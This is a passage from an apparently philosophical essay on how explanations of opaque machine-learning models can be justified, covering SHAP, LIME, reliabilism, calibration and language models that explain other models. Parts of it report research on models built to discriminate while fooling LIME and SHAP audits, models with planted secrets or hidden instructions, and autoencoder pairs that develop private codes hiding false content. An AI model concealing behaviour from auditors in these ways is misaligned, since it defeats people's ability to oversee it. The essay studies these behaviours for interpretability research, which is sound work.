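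A designer can make the average 40, or any other number, by changing only the scores of people whose incomes are very different from the applicant's. This works whatever the model does near her income, and leaves that behavior unchanged, so the example doesn't depend on the averages happening to match. The proof uses a general version of this construction.

Suppose she adopts some rule for reading the explanation, perhaps one that involves tossing a coin. Since she sees the same +10 at both banks, the rule tells her that more income helps with the same probability $\tau$ at each. She is right with probability $\tau$ at the first bank and $1 - \tau$ at the second. The theorem states this as

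$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is her worst-case chance of being right about models of one kind and sensitivity her worst-case chance for models of the other kind. Somebody who ignores the explanation and guesses can do equally well.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some baseline cases lie outside the range she is asking about. The class of possible models must also include ones made of straight pieces joined together, as ordinary neural networks are. No complete and linear attribution can then guarantee, by itself, an answer to whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. The theorem doesn't cover methods that lack these two properties, such as LIME, and it doesn't apply if the user already knows that the model is linear.

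It is also a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce models like the second bank's. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 cases and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10 percent of its range. They ran the network on the altered cases to see whether the output rose with the feature and whether it responded much at all, then checked whether the attributions led to the right answers. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

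This experiment had the ground truth that Hedström and colleagues say is missing. The question was what would happen to the output if one feature changed, and the researchers could answer it by running the model. They recommend that users also decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly. Premise 3 is weaker for questions of this kind, as it was when a tester changed only an applicant's income and reran $f$.

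### Tests of the tests

When users ask for a general score of faithfulness, the chain of justifications does get longer. Hedström and colleagues compared three explanation methods on a classifier of handwritten digits. One test of faithfulness ranked the gradient method first, and another ranked it last. To decide which test to trust, they built MetaQuantus, a program that evaluates tests of explanations.

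MetaQuantus checks how a test's scores respond to small and large changes, since checking whether the test measures faithfulness would require the ground truth. It first changes the image or the network's weights so slightly that the predicted class stays the same, for example by adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel. A good test should then give nearly the same scores as before and rank the explanation methods in the same order. MetaQuantus then changes the image or the weights enough to change the prediction. A good test should now give scores that are clearly different and worse. The test's overall mark is the average of the four resulting numbers, each between 0 and 1.

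None of the ten tests scored close to 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Pixel-Flipping and the weight-randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues both scored about 0.70, while Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.48. After a tiny disturbance, only about a third of the explanation methods kept their rank under Faithfulness Correlation. The experiment ranked three methods, so random shuffling would have given the same figure on average.

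The overall mark is little evidence that a test measures faithfulness, as another of the ten tests shows. Complexity measures how widely the scores in a map are spread, using only the map. Its ranking of the methods stayed the same after small disturbances, and it got an overall mark of 0.56, higher than Faithfulness Correlation, although it was never meant to measure whether the map is true of the model. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable test need not be valid. They also suggest that the randomisation tests may have done well because they already involve random disturbances, like the procedure used to mark them.

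MetaQuantus assumes that if the prediction stays the same, the explanation's quality should too. But a network could switch from one feature to another without changing its prediction, just as the bank could replace the postcode rule with the income rule without changing most of its decisions. MetaQuantus would give a lower score to a test that detected the switch. It also gives its four numbers equal weight, which is open to question.

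Nobody knows what score is high enough, either. Löfström and colleagues looked for threshold values in the fifteen surveys they reviewed and found none, so a tester can say that one method scored better than another but not that either is good enough to use.

Practice supports premise 3 quite well for general scores of faithfulness. An explanation method needs a test, that test needs a test of its own, and the developers of the second test say it can't establish validity. This series of tests is short and ends in assumptions that people can discuss, such as that an explanation of a wrecked network should score worse. But these assumptions don't show that the original explanation was faithful.

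### Explanations that come with a proof

A proof about the model could replace the whole series of tests. For example, to prove that an applicant's postcode was enough on its own for $f$ to refuse her, someone has to show that $f$ refuses every possible applicant with that postcode. With two income levels, that means checking two cases. Similarly, anyone can prove from the three-rule arrest list that more than three prior offences guarantee a prediction of arrest at any age. Such claims are true or false of the model without reference to a baseline, masking colour or measure of closeness, and a second person can check the proof without trusting whoever produced it.

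Proving that some features guarantee an output is hard because there can be too many combinations of the other features to check. If 30 other features can each be yes or no, there are about a billion combinations. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels with half the pixels fixed, there are about $10^{118}$. Automated reasoning programs can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They also need access to the model's weights or code, which a company like the owner of COMPAS may refuse to give. And since a proof has to cover every possible input, including images that look like static, the pixels needed to guarantee an output may make up most of the picture, which would explain very little.

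Bilodeau and colleagues offer a cheaper guarantee that needs only the model's outputs. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the output responds to one feature within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. She assumes that the output never changes faster than some rate $L$. If it moves by as much as $\varepsilon$ anywhere in that range, it can't jump there and back, so it must differ from its usual value over a stretch of the range. She tries $n$ random values and looks for any difference. The test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real response is

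$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries detect a response 92 percent of the time. But if the tester can only establish that $L$ is at most 100, she needs about 575 queries to reach 90 percent. If she has the network's weights, she can calculate an upper limit on $L$ from them, but these limits tend to be far too high. If she doesn't have the weights, she has to assume a value, which a sceptic can ask her to justify.

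The number of queries needed also rises steeply with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing ten features together, such as ten pixels where a watermark might be, takes roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate of over 90 percent. That figure is consistent with the number of queries multiplying by 2.5 with each added feature. At that rate, twenty pixels would take about 200 million queries, and a watermark on a real photograph covers far more than twenty pixels.

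## Where the chain of justification can stop

A tester who has to assume a limit on how fast a model's output changes may be unable to defend that assumption to a sceptic. If she can't, premises 3 and 5 imply that her test justifies nothing. Reliabilists reply that the chain can stop at a process that usually produces true beliefs. Other philosophers hold that beliefs can support one another, or accept that the chain goes on forever. People who check explanation methods rely on versions of all these answers, usually without naming them.

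### Being justified and being able to show it

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates reliabilism with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert are watching birds when a pink-spotted flycatcher lands on a branch. Both believe that it is one, but only the expert is justified, because the novice guessed and the expert's way of recognising birds is usually right. Reliabilists don't require her to describe what her brain did, which she can't do, or to prove that her way of recognising birds is reliable.

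If this is correct, premise 3 is false. The loan officer with the reliable software is justified in believing its report, even without a second method to confirm it.

The philosopher William Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from justifying it to somebody. A child who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing that it is there, though she couldn't defend her eyesight against a sceptic. Stopping the chain here can look like cheating, since the officer has nothing to say to the applicant, but Alston argued that such suspicions confuse the two. The sceptic can question anything the officer cites in her defence, but it doesn't follow that she was unjustified before he started asking.

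The distinction helps the officer more than it helps the bank. Someone at the bank had to choose the software, and until she has evidence about it, she can say only that her staff will be justified if it is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people in her position can't just assume that a system's results are correct, because errors could have serious moral and legal consequences. They have to assess the system and justify their disposition to believe it. The regress of showing therefore remains for her, but only as long as someone has a doubt that she needs to answer.

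Reliabilists also have to say which process must be reliable, which philosophers call the generality problem. When an officer relies on one of LIME's explanations, the process could be described as LIME, as LIME with its default settings for tables, or as LIME applied to her bank's model. Suppose LIME correctly names the most important feature in 90 percent of all cases but in only 40 percent of cases where two columns are strongly correlated. If her bank's columns are correlated, her belief came from a process that is 90 percent reliable under the broader description and 40 percent reliable under the narrower one. The 40 percent figure is clearly the one she should care about, but few testers have measured anything so specific.

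Smart and colleagues give an example of a reliable method that can fail when the range of cases changes. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, which works well around ponds. But oil polarises light even more strongly, so near an oil spill they land in the oil and get stuck.

An explanation method can be reliable only about questions that have correct answers. A tester can count how often a method correctly predicts whether a higher income would have changed the decision. But the question "How much did income contribute?" has no correct answer until somebody chooses a baseline, so until then a reliabilist can't say whether a method that answers it is reliable.

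### Durán's reliability indicators

The most developed reliabilist account of algorithms is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Jongsma used in their displacement argument. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) contrasts it with justification through transparency. On the transparency view, a person $S$ is justified in believing an algorithm's output if somebody shows $S$, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and $S$ has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path. On Durán's view, $S$ is justified in believing the output if and only if it was generated by a reliable algorithmic system, meaning one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time.

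Reliability here means more than a good record. Durán follows Alston in asking what the system would do across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. To judge this, people look for three types of reliability indicator:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and the results of validation.
- Scientific practice covers the expertise of the builders and how well the algorithm incorporates accepted concepts, theories and findings.
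- The social construction of reliability is the process by which a community of researchers tries to replicate the results, argues about them and decides which errors to tolerate.

Durán illustrates all three with BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data early in the Covid-19 pandemic and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment. Its search algorithm had a record of success in similar tasks, and its graph of diseases, genes and drugs drew on established biology. Other researchers then objected that baricitinib might suppress part of the body's defence against viruses and harm patients with weak immune systems, and the team accepted limits on when to rely on the result.

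For LIME, the first type of indicator would include Garreau and von Luxburg's proofs and the tests on models with planted reasons. The second would include whether switching features off independently makes sense for the data. For the third, there is a large critical literature.

Durán adds that techniques with visible successes tend to endure and that programmers learn from visible failures. Programmers changed their practices after software errors caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients overdoses. This process works poorly for explanation methods, because an applicant who receives the wrong reason for a refusal usually never finds out. A method can stay popular for years while many of its failures go unnoticed, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is reliable.

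Alston's distinction also reveals an ambiguity in Durán's account. By his definition, the system only has to be reliable. Elsewhere he writes that people get justification by identifying the indicators, which is closer to showing that a belief is justified. A sceptic can question each indicator, for instance by asking why validation on last year's patients should count for this year's. Durán accepts that the indicators are provisional, and he leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict.

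### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's main test case is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network picked out traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curvature of the mouth. Its AUC was 0.9540.

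An AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs, here one photograph from each group, and not how many single faces it classifies correctly, though Durán takes this one to mean that the network classified about 95 percent of them correctly. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent. So the original result was probably not due to overfitting, and the photographs did differ in some way that correlated with the labels.

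None of this shows that faces reveal criminality. The curvature of a mouth depends partly on whether the person was smiling in the picture. Durán objects that criminality is a socially constructed category, shaped by laws and economic conditions, and that the network has no connection with criminology or psychology. The network does well on some indicators of the first type but fails on the second type.

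Another, simpler reliabilist objection is that the process could be fairly reliable on Wu and Zhang's photographs but very unreliable among the general public. Suppose the network really did classify 95 percent of each group correctly, and somebody used it on 10,000 people of whom 100 were criminals. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the others, so only 16 percent of the people it flagged would be criminals. Among the photographs, where roughly two in five people were in the "criminal" group, the figure would be about 92 percent.

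Durán also draws a lesson about transparency, arguing that when Wu and Zhang defend the outputs by citing the network's accuracy, they circularly justify the outputs with the same internal functions that computed them. But citing an AUC isn't circular in this way, because an AUC compares outputs with recorded labels and can be calculated without looking inside the network. It is an indicator of technical performance, so the case shows that this type of indicator isn't enough by itself, which is a lesson about computational reliabilism rather than transparency.

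The charge of circularity does fit a different argument. Suppose somebody defended the label "criminal" by saying that the network had relied on the curve of the man's mouth, and then defended relying on mouths by saying that the network does so. That would be circular, because the network's use of a consideration is no evidence that the consideration is good. It is excellent evidence for the faithfulness claim, though. Internal evidence is circular when people offer it for the reliability claim or the good-reason claim, but the regress argument concerns faithfulness.

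Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of post hoc methods could use an explanation to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant to crime. He allows that this could in principle provide the kind of reasons that justification requires.

### Rare errors and the right to object

Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that reliability depends on what happens in most cases, while some errors are too serious to average out. If a face-recognition program with an excellent record places one innocent person at a crime scene, Humphreys thinks people may have to stop calling it reliable, even though its success rate has barely changed.

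One of Durán's examples is the rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software failed when converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format that was too small to hold it. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. The guidance software did have a record of working reliably, but only on Ariane 4.

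The same problem can affect explanation methods. Suppose software explains 200 refusals and gets 199 right. In the remaining case, where the applicant most needed the truth, the model refused her because of her race, but the software gives low income as the reason. If the software fails whenever race decides, it is very unreliable for telling whether race decided a case, even though 99.5 percent of its explanations are correct. The generality problem matters in practice here, because a regulator would have to test the method on models that discriminate.

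Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about belief but think it fails for decisions that need a moral justification, because people must be able to contest such decisions and someone must be accountable for them. A prisoner who stays in jail longer because of a risk score can't tell the model about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues recommend a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model's outputs.

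Part of this objection applies equally to interpretable models, because a three-rule list can't listen to extenuating circumstances either. But the prisoner can read the list, find that it counts three prior offences where he has one, and complain. With a black box he needs an explanation to do this, and he needs to be able to defend the explanation to a judge. An officer who is justified only in the reliabilist's sense can't help him much. Contesting a decision therefore requires showing, even if believing doesn't. (Whether a justified belief is enough to act on is a separate matter.)

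### When methods agree

Testers who have no correct answer to check against often compare explanations with one another. This is the circular option in the trilemma, because each explanation gets its support from the others. *How can we trust opaque systems?* cites the biologist Richard Levins's remark that truth is "the intersection of independent lies" and turns the idea into two criteria.

The first, explanatory robustness, requires different methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same case, and different explanations of different cases. The second concerns a single method. Let $z_i$ be a case together with the model's output for it, $X(z_i)$ the method's explanation, and $d'$ and $d$ measures of distance between cases and between explanations. The method is robust if

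$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) < \delta,$$

$$d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) > \delta'.$$

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones.

Existing methods often fail. Several kinds of saliency map changed when researchers added a constant to every input of a network, even though the network's predictions stayed the same. Another group tested many methods on the first condition. None fully met it, though gradient methods did better than methods like LIME that use only the model's outputs.

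Passing is less informative. For the 900 applicants on whom $f$ and the surrogate $g$ agree, $g$ gives the explanation "high income" to everyone from postcode A and "low income" to everyone from postcode B. Here $g$ meets both conditions perfectly, but its explanation is wrong for all 900 applicants.

A faithful method, however, can fail the second condition. A rich applicant and a poor one from postcode A are very different people, yet the correct explanation of both approvals is their postcode. The paper allows exceptions and proposes a weaker version in which different cases only probably get different explanations, but such exceptions would not be rare for $f$. The tester could choose a distance measure that ignores income, but to justify that choice she would need to know that $f$ ignores income, which is what she wanted to learn from the explanation.

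Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a decision depended on either income or postcode, and two methods each name the right one 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent, so when they agree, they are right $64/68$ of the time, or about 94 percent. If they always err together, they agree every time and are right in 80 percent of cases, the same as one method alone.

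Popular methods share some errors. LIME and SHAP both query the model on altered copies of a case, and many of these copies look nothing like real people. In 2020, Dylan Slack and his co-authors exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an altered copy. LIME and SHAP could then both report the harmless rule. The paper on robustness leaves it to later experiments to determine how strongly meeting its criteria correlates with being correct.

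In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) is more optimistic about combining checks. He lists six, which include comparing methods, comparing explanations of different models trained on the same data, adding noise, masking the highlighted features and creating cases in which certain features differ. He argues that no single check is foolproof but that together they can provide strong validation.

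The checks on Peters's list are not equally useful, though. Comparing explanations across models can mislead, because two equally accurate models may use different features, as the postcode and income rules do. Masking or changing features tests the model directly, so the evidence doesn't depend on one explanation supporting another. Peters is right that all empirical science involves some uncertainty. But scientists can often estimate how uncertain they are, while a tester can't work out how often the explanations are wrong just from their passing all six checks.

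### Detectors and thermometers

Scientists have faced a similar regress with instruments. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) describes the version that the sociologist Harry Collins made famous, in which a correct result is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct result. Collins had studied the dispute over the physicist Joseph Weber's claim, made around 1970, that he had detected gravitational waves. Other groups found nothing. Nobody knew what a good detector should have detected, so nobody could tell whether the other groups' detectors were worse than Weber's or the waves weren't there. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017), Collins held that only an agreement from outside the experiment could break the circle.

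Franklin replied that physicists break the regress by calibration. They feed the apparatus a signal they already understand and see whether it detects the signal. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into their detectors, and the detectors picked them up. Collins objected that this works only if the pulses resemble gravitational waves closely enough, which was part of the dispute.

Testers can calibrate explanation methods in the same way, using models with planted reasons. Collins's objection applies here too, because an artificial model may not resemble a deployed one. The physicists did send their pulses into the detector they were using, and a tester might try to copy this by adding a known signal to the bank's own model. For example, she could wrap the model in a program with an extra field that adds 3 points to the score when ticked, then check whether the explanation method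 finds those 3 points.

A calibration signal has to be one that a bad method could miss, but SHAP's linearity guarantees that it would pass this test whatever the rest of the model did. SHAP would recover the 3 points even at the two banks whose models respond to income in opposite ways, and it would still give income the same score at both.

The problem arose in a purer form with thermometers. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how scientists found out which thermometers were right when they had no correct thermometer to compare them with. A thermometer with an evenly divided scale is accurate only if its fluid expands evenly as the temperature rises, and checking that requires already knowing the temperature.

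In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided the question by testing thermometers of the same type against each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, without assuming anything about how air expands. In Chang's account, scientists had also started from the bodily sense of hot and cold, which they could partly trust. They built instruments that mostly agreed with it, then used the instruments to correct it.

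Regnault's test is close to the robustness criterion for a single method, and it has the same limit, since thermometers that agree could all be wrong. Testers of explanation methods also have facts to start from. They can check directly whether changing one feature changes an output, and they know that a feature the model never reads should get no weight, so they can reject methods that conflict with these facts.

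The comparison is weaker in other ways. Regnault's thermometers were all meant to measure the same quantity, so if two disagreed, at least one was wrong, whereas LIME and SHAP may disagree because they measure different things. Later physicists also had a theory of heat that explained why the best thermometers worked, but we have no comparably strong theory of what a network's reasons are. Finally, water boils at the same temperature wherever the pressure is the same, but an explanation method that succeeds on one network may fail on the next.

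The philosopher Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning can't be reduced to the kind of trust people have in either instruments or experts. This claim is about the models, but LIME is more like an ordinary instrument than are the networks it explains, because people designed every step of it and can prove some things about its behaviour.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

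Some explanations need no calibration because scientists use them only to decide what to investigate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that this use can make post hoc methods legitimate scientific tools. Its first principle, "mediated understanding", is that knowledge comes from going back and forth between the model's behaviour, the explanation method, expert knowledge and experiments. Its second, "bounded factivity", is that an explanation may be false in some respects as long as its users state its limits and test its implications.

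Its example is a study of type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained models to recognise the disease in images of pancreatic tissue, using six stains that mark different structures. Doctors associate diabetes mainly with beta cells, which make insulin, but the explanations indicated that the best model relied mainly on other cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells, lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The association held after they adjusted for age, sex and body mass index.

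The chain of justification for the claim about fat cells consists of tissue measurements and statistics. It has the ordinary uncertainties of medical research, but no link in it depends on whether the explanation was faithful. The researchers could have confirmed the idea in the same way wherever they got it, so the confirmed finding doesn't show that the model used the distance to fat cells.

The defence therefore works for scientists who want to learn about diabetes, but not for an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her, because she is asking about the model and a study of who repays loans wouldn't answer her. The paper covers only scientific models that researchers can access, which excludes systems like COMPAS. It also admits that nobody has yet made "bounded" measurable, which leaves open how false an explanation may be.

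### A chain without an end

Peter Klein, the best-known defender of infinitism, accepts that reasons go on forever and rejects premise 5. In his view, a belief is justified only if an endless supply of further, non-repeating reasons is available to the believer, who has to give only as many as the situation calls for. A tester could then be provisionally justified by her first few tests, even though someone could always ask for another. Critics reply that if every reason gets its support only from the next one, no reason has any support to pass on. Atkinson and Peijnenburg use probabilities to answer this objection. Suppose each claim in the chain has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The first claim's probability is then $0.3 + 0.6p$, where $p$ is the probability of the second, and if the pattern continues forever, every claim has a probability of 0.75.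 Distant claims have little effect on the first one. Whether the claim ten links along is certainly true or certainly false changes the first claim's probability by less than one percentage point. So premise 5 isn't true of every endless chain. But this argument requires conditional probabilities like the 0.9 and 0.3, and for general tests of faithfulness nobody knows how probable an explanation is when it passes or when it fails.

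### Does outside evidence make the explanation idle?

All these answers, except perhaps infinitism, justify an explanation method with evidence from outside the explanation, such as proofs, calibration or a record of success. But if such evidence can't justify trust in an opaque system, it can't justify trust in the explanation method either. If it can, the bank could collect the same kind of evidence about the black box and trust it directly, which would make the explanation unnecessary.

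Peters's comparison with a neuroradiologist supports the second option. The neuroradiologist diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan, points to the plaques she saw, describes her training and cites her excellent record. Peters thinks these are strong reasons to accept her diagnosis. He also thinks human minds are opaque, so nobody, including her, can be sure that the plaques led her to it. If her record justifies the diagnosis anyway, her colleagues can accept it without a faithful account of her reasoning.

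The two bodies of evidence support different claims, although the dilemma assumes they support the same one. Evidence that the black box is usually right supports the reliability claim, but the faithfulness claim needs evidence that the explanation method describes the black box correctly. If the postcode and income rules are equally accurate, a tester can't tell from repayment records which one the bank is using, but she can find out in a minute by changing an applicant's income and rerunning the model. She still needs the records to know how good the model is.

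The reply fails when the evidence for the explanation method is too general. A bank that trusts LIME because it is popular and comes from respected researchers could trust a credit model with the same credentials for the same reasons. Neither belief would have much support, and trusting LIME would hardly strengthen the case for trusting the credit model. To show that an explanation is faithful, the bank needs evidence about how LIME performs on models like its own, preferably including some direct queries to the model.

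People also can't always assess reliability without knowing what a model uses. Durán's second type of indicator is whether an algorithm fits accepted knowledge. This was easy to judge for the face classifier, because its only input was a photograph of a face, but it is harder for a network with hundreds of inputs. Durán illustrates how experts come to doubt a system with the finding that asthma lowered predicted risk in pneumonia patients. He describes the system as a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues found the pattern by reading an interpretable model.

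Knowing the model's reasons also helps people judge how long its good record will last. Suppose high earners repay their loans, $f$ has been right 90 percent of the time, and a developer starts building expensive flats in postcode B. A loan officer who knows only the record has to wait for the recorded accuracy to fall. It may never fall, because the bank will refuse the new residents and so won't learn that they would have repaid. An officer who is justified in believing that $f$ decides by postcode can tell the bank to stop using $f$ before any of the new residents apply.

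## Explanations produced by models that are themselves opaque

Large language models are far more opaque than LIME, yet researchers now use them to explain other language models, and sometimes copies of the same model. Here the regress looks literal, because a user who can't follow one model gets an explanation from a second model she can't follow either, and an explanation of the second would probably come from a third.

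### A model that describes neurons

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. It does this in layers, each containing thousands of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every token in a text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe what neurons respond to in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

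The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* lists three steps. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description, such as "years between 2000 and 2003". GPT-4 then predicts how strongly a neuron fitting that description would respond to each token. Finally, a program scores the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

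GPT-4, itself an opaque model, both writes the description of the neuron and simulates its activations. Comparing the simulated activations with the real ones provides an outside check, because the real ones come from running GPT-2. If GPT-4's description is nonsense, its predictions should fail to match the real activations, and this mismatch can be measured without knowing why GPT-4 wrote nonsense. For the same reason, Watson's analyst can use a second model she doesn't understand, so long as she can measure its error.

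OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that the "vast majority" of the 307,200 descriptions scored poorly. About 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6 percent, scored at least 0.8. The announcement also reports that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of these top descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The neurons responded to only 64 percent of the test phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50 percent of the phrases that the neurons responded to. Within this group, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores did no better in the audit.

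The fault lay partly in the outside check. It used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". Half the description is wrong, but the check can reveal this only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is

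$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005,$$

so the wrong description would almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions suggested. For instance, a tester can prompt the model with "The year after 2023 is" and replace one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt with a different year. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, its answer should change. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles their descriptions suggested. A description can therefore be fairly accurate about when a neuron responds without identifying what the model's output depended on.

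This audit also used an opaque model, since GPT-3.5 wrote many of the test sentences. But the researchers read the sentences, found over 95 percent valid and removed the bad ones. A person can check whether a sentence mentions a year without an explanation of GPT-3.5.

### Models that put activations into words

Newer methods read a layer's whole state, a list of thousands of numbers that researchers call an activation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it reads. The paper cites research in which models explained their own computations better than a different model did.

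Researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models had learned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability tool. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracles scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier tool. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, a method that ignores activations did better than the oracles. It starts a sentence such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

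An oracle that is right 21 percent of the time may be a good source of words to test, but a user who believes its answer will usually be wrong. She also gets no warning, because the researchers did not train the oracles to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues call the approach "black-box interpretability" and concede that it cannot trace mechanisms.

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits what they can practise on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this limit by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs of English, and a reconstructor turns the English back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards both for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$. With $\bar{h}$ as the average activation, their score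 is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The versions for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Unlike the comparison with GPT-2's real activations, this score tests the English description only through a second opaque model, the reconstructor, which was trained alongside the first. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, and that a false description can provide it.

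Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a public autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing specific claims in its descriptions with false ones. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. That is a lower bound, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Still, the high score evidently came from the gist of the descriptions, not their details.

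Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes where the true content was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes. For example, a verbaliser might write "the seller lives in Paris" whenever the price is high. The reconstructor would learn to recover the price from "Paris", so the pair would score well even though the sentence was false. Dingeto exposed these codes with a separately trained reconstructor, which hardly responded to the coded words but still responded to the true claims.

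Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their own autoencoders and found little evidence of any. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But they found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input text at "a substantial rate", which did not fall with training. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often right.

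### Checking what the descriptions say about the model

A reader can check claims about the input by looking at it, but claims about what the model was doing with the input need other evidence. The best example comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that somebody had translated into English paired with responses still in the original language. Anyone with access to the data can confirm this mismatch without trusting the autoencoder.

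They also tried changing the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The model then switched from the rabbit to the mouse about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

Šekrst and Geld think such results support less than they seem to. The push carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt about mice. Such a response shows that the state affects the output, but not that the description of the state was correct.

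The problem is worse for the claim that a model believes researchers are testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, made the tests more realistic, and pushed the model towards or away from suspicion. The descriptions changed as they expected each time. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the descriptions would have changed in the same way if the model had registered only the artificial wording of the tests. The autoencoder's descriptions may reflect something real in the model but mislabel it.

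Where researchers know the answer, results are mixed but often good. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared Taboo models with the originals they were made from, and reports that describing the difference revealed the secret word for most of them. However, the method did not match the best existing tools at detecting harmful fine-tuning.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could identify which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. The model was given either the essay or descriptions of its own activations while reading it. It did better with the descriptions under almost all of 32 ways of asking about this and similar hidden attributes, so the descriptions contained information that the model had but did not readily state. This result does not show whether the writer's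 native language affected anything else the model wrote, a question that was also separate for the neurons.

### Reasons a model writes for itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is only part of what the model computes, and the rest takes place in activations that the text may not describe. The written reasoning can look like the reasons of an interpretable model, since the same model produces both the reasons and the answer, but a judge who reads the three-rule list reads the whole computation.

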